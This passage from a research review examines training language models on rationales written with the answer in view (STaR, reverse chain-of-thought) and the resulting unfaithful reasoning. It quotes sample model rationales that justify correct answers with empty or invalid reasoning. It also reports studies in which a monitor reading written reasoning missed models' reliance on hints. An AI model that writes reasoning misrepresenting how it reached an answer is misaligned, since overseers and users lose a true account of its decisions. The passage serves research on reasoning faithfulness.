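The comparison between the last two results is the most informative about the filter, because the model had the tool in both cases. Poesia and colleagues showed the model no answers, so their experiment tests the filter and not the hint. Critics infer that if a one-in-two chance of passing was enough to stall the loop, a hint that lets nearly everything through should be worse. That follows only if hinted rationales are no sounder than unhinted ones before filtering, which people who regard hinted rationales as inference from the answer dispute.

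Another experiment by the same group is a reason not to overstate the result, because training on unverified reasoning still helped, though less than training on reasoning written with the tool. The group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model, on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic problems and then tested it on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from standardized exams. Accuracy was 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on solutions written without the tool, and 65% after training on solutions written with it.

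The problem persists in newer models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six types of flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers from a version of Qwen3-4B. In one type, the "miracle step", the model completes a crucial step by a process that annotators found disconnected or incomprehensible.

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that it is a reason to check rationales better, whoever wrote them. LogicGuide certifies a step if it follows from the model's formal assumptions, whether or not the writer knew the answer. It would pass a valid chain of inferences worked out backwards from the answer, but not the courthouse rationale. This reply is strong where programs can check the steps, but STaR had no such check for everyday knowledge.

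### Bad reasons for correct answers

Zelikman and colleagues published a catalogue of faults that they had noticed in rationales for CommonsenseQA. All of the final answers were correct.

| Pattern | Question and answer | What the model offered as reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question implies answer | What might someone get from learning about science? Increased knowledge | The answer must be something one gets from learning about science, which would increase knowledge |
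| Begging the question | A singer's foot got caught on a wire and he had a small what? Stumble | The answer must be something that would make the singer stumble |
| Exercise to the reader | Where can one gain knowledge, other than school or text? Meeting | The answer must be a place of that kind, and it is a meeting |
| World-state assertion | A person's hand hurts after hitting a bottle. What might happen to the bottle? Breaking | The bottle is broken |
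| Red herring | A squirrel ran up to its home. Where is the small dog likely to be barking up? Tree | Squirrels are not small dogs |

The science rationale gives no reason to choose increased knowledge over "see things differently" or "appreciation of nature", which were also options. The bottle rationale states as fact what happened to one particular bottle, when it should have relied on what bottles generally do. The remark about squirrels is true but irrelevant to the answer.

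These texts read like justifications, but the catalogue is not evidence against the rationalization step in particular. Zelikman and colleagues write that they met such cases throughout their experiments, and they attribute only a sixth pattern, hint short-cutting, to hints. The other patterns also appear where there was no hint. For example, a model trained without the rationalization step was asked what a man had a passion for doing on the mountain every winter. It wrote that the answer must be something he did when winter arrived, and that the answer was to ski.

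The worked examples are probably part of the cause, since most of them begin "The answer must be" and give one supporting sentence. A weak model can copy that form without giving a real reason. Hinted rationales have the same fault. In the sample of ten that GPT-J wrote before fine-tuning, three restate the question and go straight to the marked option with no reason.

Zelikman and colleagues allow that the rationales in the first pattern may be useful to the model even though people find them opaque, and they note that restating a question more simply before answering it often works. This is a fair defense for CommonsenseQA, where many questions need little reasoning beyond a single fact, such as that dogs bark to communicate with each other.

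A more specific worry is that the model writes a hinted rationale only where its own reasoning went wrong, so these texts always argue for a conclusion it did not reach by itself. Many of the questions are just hard, but others have doubtful official answers, and rationalization trains the model to defend those as well. Zelikman and colleagues also worry that STaR will amplify a social bias if that bias helps to predict a dataset's answers. They think rationalization makes this worse because it draws out biased answers that the model might not have given otherwise.

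### What the crowdworkers ranked

In STaR's human evaluation, people preferred the trained model's rationales to the original model's, but the study's design means that this result does little to answer these complaints. Zelikman and colleagues chose 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. Each question had three rationales, one from the original model, one from the trained model and one that a person had written for the dataset of Rajani and colleagues. Each of the 20 crowdworkers ranked the three rationales for ten questions.

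The instructions told crowdworkers that the answer was predetermined and asked which explanation justified it best. They were to accept the answer given at the end even if another option was valid and perhaps more reasonable, and even if the explanation itself named a different one. Like the hinted writer, the crowdworkers knew the answer and judged whether a text supported it, so their rankings cannot show whether any of the rationales would have led a person or a model to the answer.

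The evaluation used a model trained without rationalization. It also covered only questions that the original model could already answer, while the rationalization step applies only to questions that a model gets wrong.

People were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to the human ones. Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that the model explains as well as a person, and some of the human explanations were very poor. One question was about where fungus grows, and the answer was "cave". The human explanation was that rivers flow through valleys, a sentence that appears more than 400 times in one version of the dataset.

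The rankings have some value, since an explanation that fails to support a correct answer is unlikely to be a valid derivation of it. But an explanation can support the answer and still conceal what produced it, and crowdworkers see only the explanation. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested whether a model had chosen a hinted option because of the hint or would have chosen it anyway. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, distinguished the two cases much better than a monitor that read the written reasoning for Qwen and Gemma models, and somewhat better for Llama.

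### Why a later team left the step out

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a loop much like STaR's on PaLM 2, a family of Google models far more capable than GPT-J. They left out rationalization because, in preliminary experiments, it led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions", meaning correct answers with incorrect reasoning. They report this in one sentence in a discussion of related work, without giving figures or explaining how they identified the false positives.

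Instead, they had the model write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.7, and kept up to ten correct ones per problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has about an 81% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 32 attempts. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance is about 28%. Sampling this many solutions therefore recovers many of the hard questions that STaR's single attempt would lose, but not all of them, since the model solved only about 5,000 of the problems even once.

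Zelikman and colleagues had found the same fault in extra sampling, at temperatures such as 0.5 or 0.7, and they preferred the hint. The two teams may have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different models. Even with worked examples, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions before training, so extra attempts mostly gave it more chances to be right by accident, while PaLM 2 could find sound solutions if it tried often enough. Neither team published figures for its comparison, and together the two reports are better evidence that the answer filter misses bad reasoning than that hints are worse than sampling.

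## The view that the origin of a rationale matters little for learning

Whether hints or extra attempts produce more bad reasoning matters only if training on bad reasoning makes a model worse. Some researchers doubt that it reliably does. They think the benefit of a rationale depends on how close it is to what the model would write itself and how many useful steps it contains. If so, it should matter little whether the rationale records a real derivation or whether its writer had seen the answer.

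### Solutions that end in a wrong answer

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on solutions that the answer filter would discard. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, write 64 solutions to each training problem from the question alone. They sorted the solutions by final answer and, where they could, kept one correct and one wrong solution per problem. They then trained three smaller models on the wrong solutions, the correct ones or human-written ones.

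The table gives the highest accuracy that the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, reached on each test.

| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, all wrong | Model solutions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target) | none exist | 16% | 36% |

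Llama-3.1-8B gained even more on GSM8K, reaching 59% after training on wrong solutions and 39% after training on human ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve about half of the MATH problems, did slightly better on them after training on human solutions. On Countdown, where a single bad operation makes the result wrong, training on correct solutions led to about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones.

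Chandra and colleagues repeated the MATH comparison five times with the small Gemma model and got the same ranking. But reporting the highest test accuracy reached during training overstates the performance of models whose accuracy fluctuates. Llama's average accuracy on MATH was lower after training on wrong solutions (15%) than after training on human solutions (17%).

To explain why wrong solutions help, they examined some individually. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses out of six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses must be among them. The correct answer is 9. One of Gemma's solutions counted the three programs with both mathematics courses three times, under different descriptions, and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. Another solution divided the programs into the right three cases but miscounted two of the cases and got 15. The answer filter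 would keep the first solution and discard the second, although only the second used a sound method.

They checked ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer solutions from Gemma in this way. Four of the correct-answer solutions had faulty reasoning, and six of the wrong-answer ones had only minor problems. The sample is tiny, but it supports their description of either kind of training set as a mixture:

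p_mix(r | x) = λ · p_c(r | x) + (1 − λ) · p_e(r | x)

Here λ is the proportion of correct reasoning steps, p_c is the distribution of correct steps, and p_e is the distribution of incorrect steps. The formula has no term for the final answer or for what the writer knew.

### Closeness and content

Chandra and colleagues tested whether closeness mattered by having the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, fell slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter version rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training set.

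That is a large gain for such a small change in perplexity, so something else may have contributed. In the example they print, the paraphrase ends with the stock final-answer sentence that the researchers' prompts ask for, and the human solution does not. A model that learns this sentence may score higher without reasoning any better.

To test the effect of content, the researchers asked the large model for solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. The model multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divided by the cube root of 4, and got 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed these solutions in different proportions with solutions that reached the correct answer.

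| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH | Training loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |
| Human solutions, for comparison | 17% | 0.86 |

The initial training loss measures how improbable the texts are under the model before it learns from them. This loss was about the same for all the mixtures, yet accuracy fell by 15 points as the content got worse. Training only on flawed solutions left the model below the 12% it had scored before any training. So a good text can be easier to learn from when it is already probable under the model, but high probability doesn't make up for worthless steps. The result also counts against any version of this view in which only the style of a rationale matters.

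### Explanations that follow the answer

Earlier experiments raised the question of whether small models need to imitate reasoning at all. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) studied distillation, in which a small student model trains on text from a larger teacher. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each multiple-choice question with its correct answer and explained why that answer was right, so its rationales were answer-conditioned. One worked example in its prompt is circular, explaining that letters are delivered by hand through the front door because that is where letters are delivered by hand.

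They placed the rationale either before or after the answer in the training text, and in some runs shuffled its words. These are the accuracies of one student, GPT-2, on CommonsenseQA:

| Training text | Rationale intact | Rationale shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | not applicable |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 34.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 69.6% |

A student trained to answer first doesn't need to write a rationale at test time, and any rationale it does write comes too late to affect the answer. Its gain must therefore come from the rationales' effect during training.

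Wadhwa and colleagues tested which part of the rationales helped. Keeping only the 15 tokens of each rationale that most influenced the answer worked as well as keeping the full text (71.3%). Replacing the rationale with 15 words similar in meaning to the answer gave almost no gain (63.8%). The rationales seem to have helped by linking the question to its answer, and the order of their tokens didn't matter as long as the student never had to write them before answering. The finding may not hold for problems that need many steps.

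### Reasoning about a different problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* and gave models reasoning unrelated to the question. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training text contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm explores it, and the correct path. For a second model, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search record from a different maze.

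On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct records found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and the model trained on swapped records did so 83.3% of the time. A model trained on paths alone succeeded 10.0% of the time. When the experiment was repeated on mazes with a more open design, accuracy was 89.1% with swapped records and 56.2% with correct ones. A program that checked the written searches step by step found no valid searches from the models trained on swapped records. Mixing correct and swapped records lowered accuracy at first, but it recovered as the swapped share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness.

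The result does not always hold. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on artificial grade-school word problems, built so that a program can check every step. They trained models on problems of up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Working in the training text | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
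|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 24.7% | 17.7% |

In arithmetic, training on the working from another problem was no better than training on no working. The model trained on swapped working got 82% of problems right across the training range, mostly short ones, while the answer-only model got 88%. The result may differ from the mazes because long arithmetic requires a model to write down intermediate results that it will need later, and a trace about other quantities cannot supply them. The scrambled text did help, and it kept the right names and numbers even though nobody could read it as a derivation.

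Order matters more in long reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps in demonstrations of long reasoning lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. After training on shuffled steps, a model began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider.

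### Useful is not the same as genuine

People who hold this view cannot treat the success of a method such as STaR as evidence that a model uses the reasoning it writes. If a model can learn to solve mazes while writing searches of other mazes, then it can give correct answers without using the searches it writes.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models to answer questions about a text, pairing each correct answer with either a correct or a deliberately wrong reasoning trace. Training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy on the test questions. For example, one question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A Llama model trained on wrong traces wrote that the fact it needed was his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still gave the correct answer,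 the History Museum of Armenia.

The traces that readers find helpful also differ from those that help the model. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four types of trace. Students trained on the long, rambling traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

Even good training texts do not guarantee valid reasoning on hard problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model only on correct, minimal reasoning. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of those invalid texts contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing each step with the problem. The researchers caution that invalid reasoning does not prove that the model did no useful computation. They also note that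 they did not measure faithfulness, which would require tests such as altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

The view therefore leaves out readers who want to learn from a rationale why a model gave its answer. For them, a rationale that raises accuracy but misreports the basis for the answer may be worse than none. The view also leaves out the effects of later training that rewards only correct answers. After such training, the accuracy of Valmeekam and colleagues' model for the more open mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

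Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found a similar recovery of accuracy. They inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised it to about 60%, whichever solutions the model had been fine-tuned on. A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples of wrong addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model a layout and that it learned to reason afterwards. Corrupt solutions still greatly reduced accuracy when fine-tuning was the only training, as it is in STaR.

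### How far this applies to answer-conditioned rationales

Most of these experiments did not use answer-conditioned rationales. Gemma wrote its wrong solutions without the answer, and programs generated the maze searches and the artificial word problems. A failed attempt by a writer who doesn't know the answer often begins with steps any solver could take and goes wrong later. An answer-conditioned rationale ends correctly, but the steps before the ending are in doubt. The finding that models learn from failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that they learn from answer-conditioned rationales.

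In one condition, Misra and colleagues corrupted the solution but kept the correct final answer, which makes it the closest to a hinted rationale that passes the answer filter. This lowered accuracy less than corrupting both the solution and the answer, or attaching a wrong answer to a correct solution. But the errors were mechanical substitutions, which look different from what a writer produces when reasoning toward a known answer.

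Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases are answer-conditioned, since the prompt contained the correct solution and called it a "hint". These paraphrases were the best training text for the larger Gemma model. But the paraphrasing model was given a person's complete derivation and told to follow its steps, so, unlike a model given STaR's hint, it didn't have to find a way to the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues gave their teacher only the answer, as in STaR, and its rationales helped, but they didn't compare these with rationales from a teacher that hadn't seen the answer. Peng and colleagues made that comparison and found small differences on open-ended tasks, which fits the view that a rationale's origin matters little, at least for such tasks.

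Hinted rationales are not always close to what the model would write without the hint. STaR generates them for questions the model got wrong, so they may contain steps it would rarely take by itself. ExPO, a more recent training method that uses answer-conditioned rationales, requires them to be probable under the model being trained.

Defining a useful step is harder. The rationale that factors 8,633 by trying 89 first contains only correct steps, so λ is 1 even though the text leaves out the search for that factor. A defender of this view can reasonably reply that a useful step must be more than correct, and that this rationale has few useful steps. But the search is missing because the writer knew the answer, so the origin of the rationale does matter.

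## Does seeing the answer change the reasoning that is written?

The factoring example rests on the assumption that a writer who knows the factors will leave out the search for them. Researchers have tested assumptions of this kind by comparing rationales written with and without access to the answer. A difference between the two would not settle the dispute by itself. People who regard writing from a known answer as inference also expect a difference, since the answer should steer the writer away from reasoning that fails. Critics need to show that the answer changes the text in ways that sound inference would not.

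### Reverse chain-of-thought generation

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question x and an answer y and writes a rationale r leading from x to y. STaR's rationalization step is one case, limited to questions the model has failed and to answers that are a number or a marked option. In the form that Peng and colleagues studied, the model gets an answer to every question, and each answer is a complete reply to a user's request.

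The experiment used 10,000 requests sampled from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max, a large model, wrote the reference answers by drafting several replies, scoring them, merging the best parts and repeating the process. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, then wrote the rationales. The standard prompt gives this model the solution first, then asks for an explanation that shows exploration, reassessment and backtracking, so the model has to describe a search it didn't need to make.

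### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues measure anchoring, the dependence of a rationale on an answer its writer could see, in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that reappear in the rationale in the same order:

A_lex = LCS(r, y) / |y|

LCS(r, y) is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the rationale r and the answer y, with gaps allowed, and |y| is the number of words in the answer. If the answer is "put them in the cart" and the rationale is "shoppers put food in a cart", the shared sequence is "put, in, cart" and the score is 3/5. The final scores also correct for words that come from the question. A writer can lower this score just by paraphrasing the answer.

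Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty as the rationale unfolds:

A_traj = (1/T) · Σ_t [ H(p(· | x, r_<t)) − H(p(· | x, y, r_<t)) ]

T is the number of tokens in the rationale, r_<t is the part that comes before token t, and H is entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about the next token. An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four. Here is an invented rationale of three tokens:

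| Token | Entropy without the answer | Entropy with the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 2 | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 3 | 2.4 bits | 0.9 bits | 1.5 bits |

The differences add up to 3.0 bits, so the score is 1.0 bit per token. At the third token, a model without the answer is about as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, while a model with the answer is about as unsure as if there were two. The second token is easy to predict with or without the answer, like a word that completes a stock phrase. Calculating the difference for every token of a long text takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues calculate it at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the rationale.

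Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps to predict the answer:

A_prob = [ ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x) ] / [ −ℓ(y | x) ]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, in bits, and −ℓ is the answer's surprisal. If ℓ is −2.0 when a model sees only the question and −0.5 when it also sees the rationale, the score is (−0.5 + 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.75. The rationale has removed three-quarters of the surprisal, and the probability of a typical answer token has risen from 25% to about 71%. If a rationale makes the answer less likely, the score is set to zero.

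### Where the rationales land

All three scores are much higher for rationales written with the answer under the standard prompt than for answer-blind ones.

| Measure | Answer-blind | Standard prompt, answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 6% | 15% |
| Trajectory (average entropy difference) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Probabilistic | 0.3% | 5.8% |

This is good evidence that the answer affects the text, but some of the difference may come from using two models. Qwen3-4B wrote the answer-blind rationales, and it may often have been reasoning towards a different reply from Qwen3-Max's. If those rationales were scored using Qwen3-Max's replies, as the design suggests, that mismatch would explain part of their low scores. A fairer baseline would be answer-blind rationales that led to the same reply, but a model will hardly ever produce the same reply twice to an open-ended request.

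To interpret the scores, Peng and colleagues replaced the rationale with each of four control texts. Each control is meant to mark one zone of a chart that plots trajectory anchoring against probabilistic anchoring. The last two columns give the controls' positions when Qwen3-8B did the scoring.

| Control text | Zone | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer-blind rationale | Reason | 0.00 | 0.00 |
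| An answer-blind rationale with the answer added at the end | Encode | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| The answer with its content words removed, leaving words like "the" and "of" | Monitor | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| The answer itself | Copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both axes divide low from high at 0.5. The second control should score low on trajectory anchoring, but it scores 0.70, which puts it in the Copy zone. For this model, the two axes do not separate the kinds of text they were designed to separate.

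Under the standard prompt, 38.0% of Qwen3-4B's rationales fell in the Reason zone, 19.8% in Encode, 26.9% in Monitor and 15.3% in Copy. Peng and colleagues describe the Reason zone as "authentic reasoning", but the percentages depend heavily on the scale, where zero is the average answer-blind score and 0.5 is the median of the average scores for the four prompting methods they compared. A rationale in the Reason zone is therefore less anchored than is typical for answer-conditioned rationales, which is a weaker claim than that its reasoning is authentic. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used a different measure instead of trajectory anchoring, and only 12.7% of the same model's rationales under the standard prompt fell in the Reason zone.

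### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tried prompts that forbid the writer to reveal the answer. One repeats three times that the explanation must not state or hint at the solution. A stronger one also forbids any sign of having looked at the solution, and threatens that the model will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if anything leaks. The scores below are on the same scale as the chart, multiplied by 100.

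| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Share in the Reason zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Ban on revealing the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Ban with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |

The bans lowered word overlap with the answer by 3% to 4% but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. This means that knowing the answer helped a model predict what came next in the reasoning even more than before. Probabilistic anchoring fell slightly. A fourth prompt, which has the model outline its reasoning before writing it out, scored lowest on all three measures.

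Peng and colleagues explain the rise with ironic process theory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's account of why people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid a thought, a person has to keep checking for it, which keeps it in mind. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that a model under a ban similarly has to keep a representation of the answer in order to check each token against it. They predict, for example, that under a ban the model will pay more attention to the answer while it writes, and that researchers will be able to read the answer more easily from its internal activations. They leave tests of these predictions to future work.

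A simpler mechanism could produce the same result. Trajectory anchoring compares a model given the question and the rationale so far with one that is also given the answer. The difference between them should shrink once the rationale states the answer, because both models then have it. If the writer holds the answer back, the difference persists. A ban could therefore raise the score just by delaying the disclosure, without any monitoring inside the model.

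The rise is also small and not very stable. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose from 49.6 to 50.8 with the ban and to 50.4 with the threat, and the share of rationales in the Reason zone rose by about one point. The first version of the paper reported that the stronger ban raised probabilistic anchoring by 20%, but the revised version reports a fall of 5.5%. The first version also relied on "entropic anchoring", a measure calculated from how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over a rationale. They later withdrew it as a main measure because it depended too much on length and formatting. When they reran it against an answer-blind baseline, the increase under the bans mostly disappeared, and they write that this claim was "no longer robust".

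Two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also judged 500 examples on a five-point scale. They scored how well a rationale stood on its own as a derivation and how much it seemed to depend on the answer. The ordinary ban changed these scores by about a tenth of a point or less, and the two judges disagreed about whether it increased or reduced dependence on the answer.

On both models, trajectory anchoring was at least as high under the ban as under the standard prompt, which supports the claim that a ban does not remove the writer's dependence on the answer. The evidence that a ban makes the dependence worse is a rise of about 11% on one small model.

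### What a high score can mean

A sound derivation should make its answer easy to predict. The rationale that factors 8,633 as (93 − 4)(93 + 4) removes nearly all the surprisal from "89 × 97", whether or not its writer had seen the factors. GPT-J's courthouse rationale, which states "center of town" without giving a reason, would also score close to 1 on probabilistic anchoring. When a question has one short answer, the score is therefore high for both good derivations and empty justifications. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning should predict the answer to some degree, which is why the comparison with answer-blind rationales matters so much.

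Most chat requests, such as a request for advice on a difficult conversation, have many acceptable replies, and even excellent reasoning does not normally determine which sentences a particular reply will contain. A rationale that makes one long reply unusually easy to predict is therefore suspicious, so probabilistic anchoring is more informative for the requests that Peng and colleagues used than for the mathematics problems that most of this dispute is about.

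Trajectory anchoring comes closer to measuring what the critics worry about, because it estimates how much less certain a student model without the answer would be at the same points in the text. But it also counts good uses of the answer. The factoring rationale that starts from 93 would score above zero even though it is sound, because a student model without the answer would be less sure that this method came next.

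The measure can also miss a large effect, because entropy captures how unsure a model is but not which token it favors. Suppose a model without the answer gives "Wait" a probability of 90% at some point, and a model with the answer gives "So" a probability of 90% there. The two entropies could be equal, and the score would then be zero even though the answer had changed the model's choice. Peng and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which detects such a change because it compares the probabilities token by token. It rose less than trajectory anchoring did, from 0.96 under the standard prompt to between 0.99 and 1.00 under the bans.

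### Correct rationales for the same mathematics problems

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, made the best independent comparison in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two rationales for each problem from the question alone, and two more from a prompt that included the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first rationale of each kind that ended in the correct answer and dropped problems that didn't have both, which left 935 matched pairs.

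| | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 24,700 characters | 18,200 characters |
| Median point at which the answer first appears | 59% of the way through | 30% of the way through |
| Answer appears in the first 5% of the text | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Answer appears in the first 20% of the text | 26.6% | 47.4% |

The answer-conditioned rationale was the shorter of the pair for 732 of the 935 problems. Answer-conditioned rationales that stated the answer in the first 20% averaged 21,400 characters, compared with 18,300 for the other answer-conditioned rationales, so a short rationale is not a reliable sign that the writer started from the conclusion.

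This design also tests whether a model shown the answer samples rationales from the posterior p(r | x, y). The answer-blind rationales in each pair do come from that posterior, because discarding wrong attempts is rejection sampling. If the hinted rationales came from it too, the two columns would match apart from chance. They differ far too much for that, so the hinted model was not sampling from the posterior with this prompt and these problems. This contradicts the assumption that a capable model can sample from the posterior without further training if its prompt includes the answer.

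An early answer is still poor evidence that a particular rationale was answer-conditioned, because 26.6% of the answer-blind rationales have one too. In an even mixture of the two kinds, a rationale that states the answer in its first 20% would have about a 64% chance of being answer-conditioned. Whether the answer appears early also depends on the problem. When the answer-conditioned rationale stated the answer early, the answer-blind rationale for the same problem also did so 48.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the other problems. Some problems may be easy enough to solve almost at once, and a short answer such as "2" can appear early by coincidence.

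Lee and colleagues partly separated the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being asked to reach it. When the prompt still contained the answer but told the model to derive the result from scratch and state it only at the end, 36.0% of the rationales stated it in their first 20%, about halfway between the two original figures. This instruction, which resembles Peng and colleagues' ban, directly controls where the answer appears. The lower figure could therefore mean that the model did more of the work before concluding, or only that it followed the instruction about when to state the answer.

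The effect also varies between models. Seeing the answer raised the share of rationales that stated it in their first 20% by 45.5 points for Phi-4-reasoning, 26.6 for Qwen3-4B, 17.9 for a model from Nvidia and 9.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output. The share barely changed (−0.2 points) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also trained on R1's output. Anyone claiming that models in general stop deriving the answer once they see it would have to explain the Llama result.

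In chat rationales, the answer's influence appears later. Peng and colleagues measured how much the first part of a rationale helps predict the reply. Under the standard prompt, the first quarter helped only about 10% as much as the whole rationale, and the first half about 39%. The difference may come from the kind of answer rather than from how the model reasons, because a reply of several paragraphs can't be stated in one line as a number can.

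Lee and colleagues found a clearer sign of copying in programming, where the "answer" is a reference program and a rationale counts as correct if its code passes the tests. Across 379 matched pairs, 92.1% of the rationales written with the reference in view repeated a fragment of it word for word, compared with 12.2% of those written without it. In the first 20% of the text, the figures were 13.0% and 1.3%. Coincidence is a less likely explanation here than when the answer is a short number, because a programming task usually has several solutions.

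These comparisons cover only problems that Qwen3-8B could solve without help. STaR uses the hint on problems its model failed, so there is no correct rationale written without the answer to compare with. The closest evidence on such problems is Lin and colleagues' test with GPT-5 as judge, which measured only plausibility.

### Backtracking and valid steps

Evidence on backtracking is less direct. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) compares two scorers of the same fixed text, one of which can see the answer. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the scorer that could see the answer gave "But wait" a much lower probability than the other did. This fits the idea that a model reconsiders less when it writes from a known answer, but neither scorer wrote any of the text.

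Critics mainly claim that answer-conditioned rationales contain more invalid steps, but none of these comparisons counted invalid steps. Lee and colleagues describe these rationales as reasoning backwards from the answer, and call the early statement of the answer the measurable symptom. The position of the answer is only indirect evidence of whether the reasoning holds, because a valid proof can state its result first and an invalid argument can leave its conclusion to the end.

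Rationales written without seeing the answer are not a perfect standard either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek R1's output, that had to find which of five runners had the greatest average speed. At the first step, the estimated probability that the model had settled on its final answer was already 0.97. It then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic before naming the runner, Evelyn. The model had not been shown the answer, but it seems to have chosen one before doing the calculation.

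Such estimates can also mislead in the other direction, by being too low at a key step. In another example from the same paper, a model had to find the minimum value of an expression and wrote an inequality showing that the expression is at least 16. The estimate at that step was 0.00, and it rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

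## Does training on these rationales raise accuracy?

Developers train models on rationales written from a known answer because they expect the models to answer more questions correctly. In most published experiments the models do, at least on questions like those in training. But the gains range from less than one percentage point to more than twenty, and few researchers have designed their experiments to find out what causes them.

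### CommonsenseQA

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on CommonsenseQA with and without the rationalization step and compared both runs with simpler methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, answering directly | 20.9% | almost none |
| GPT-J with worked examples, writing rationales | 36.6% | almost none |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% |
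| STaR without the rationalization step | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| STaR with the rationalization step | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | 100% |

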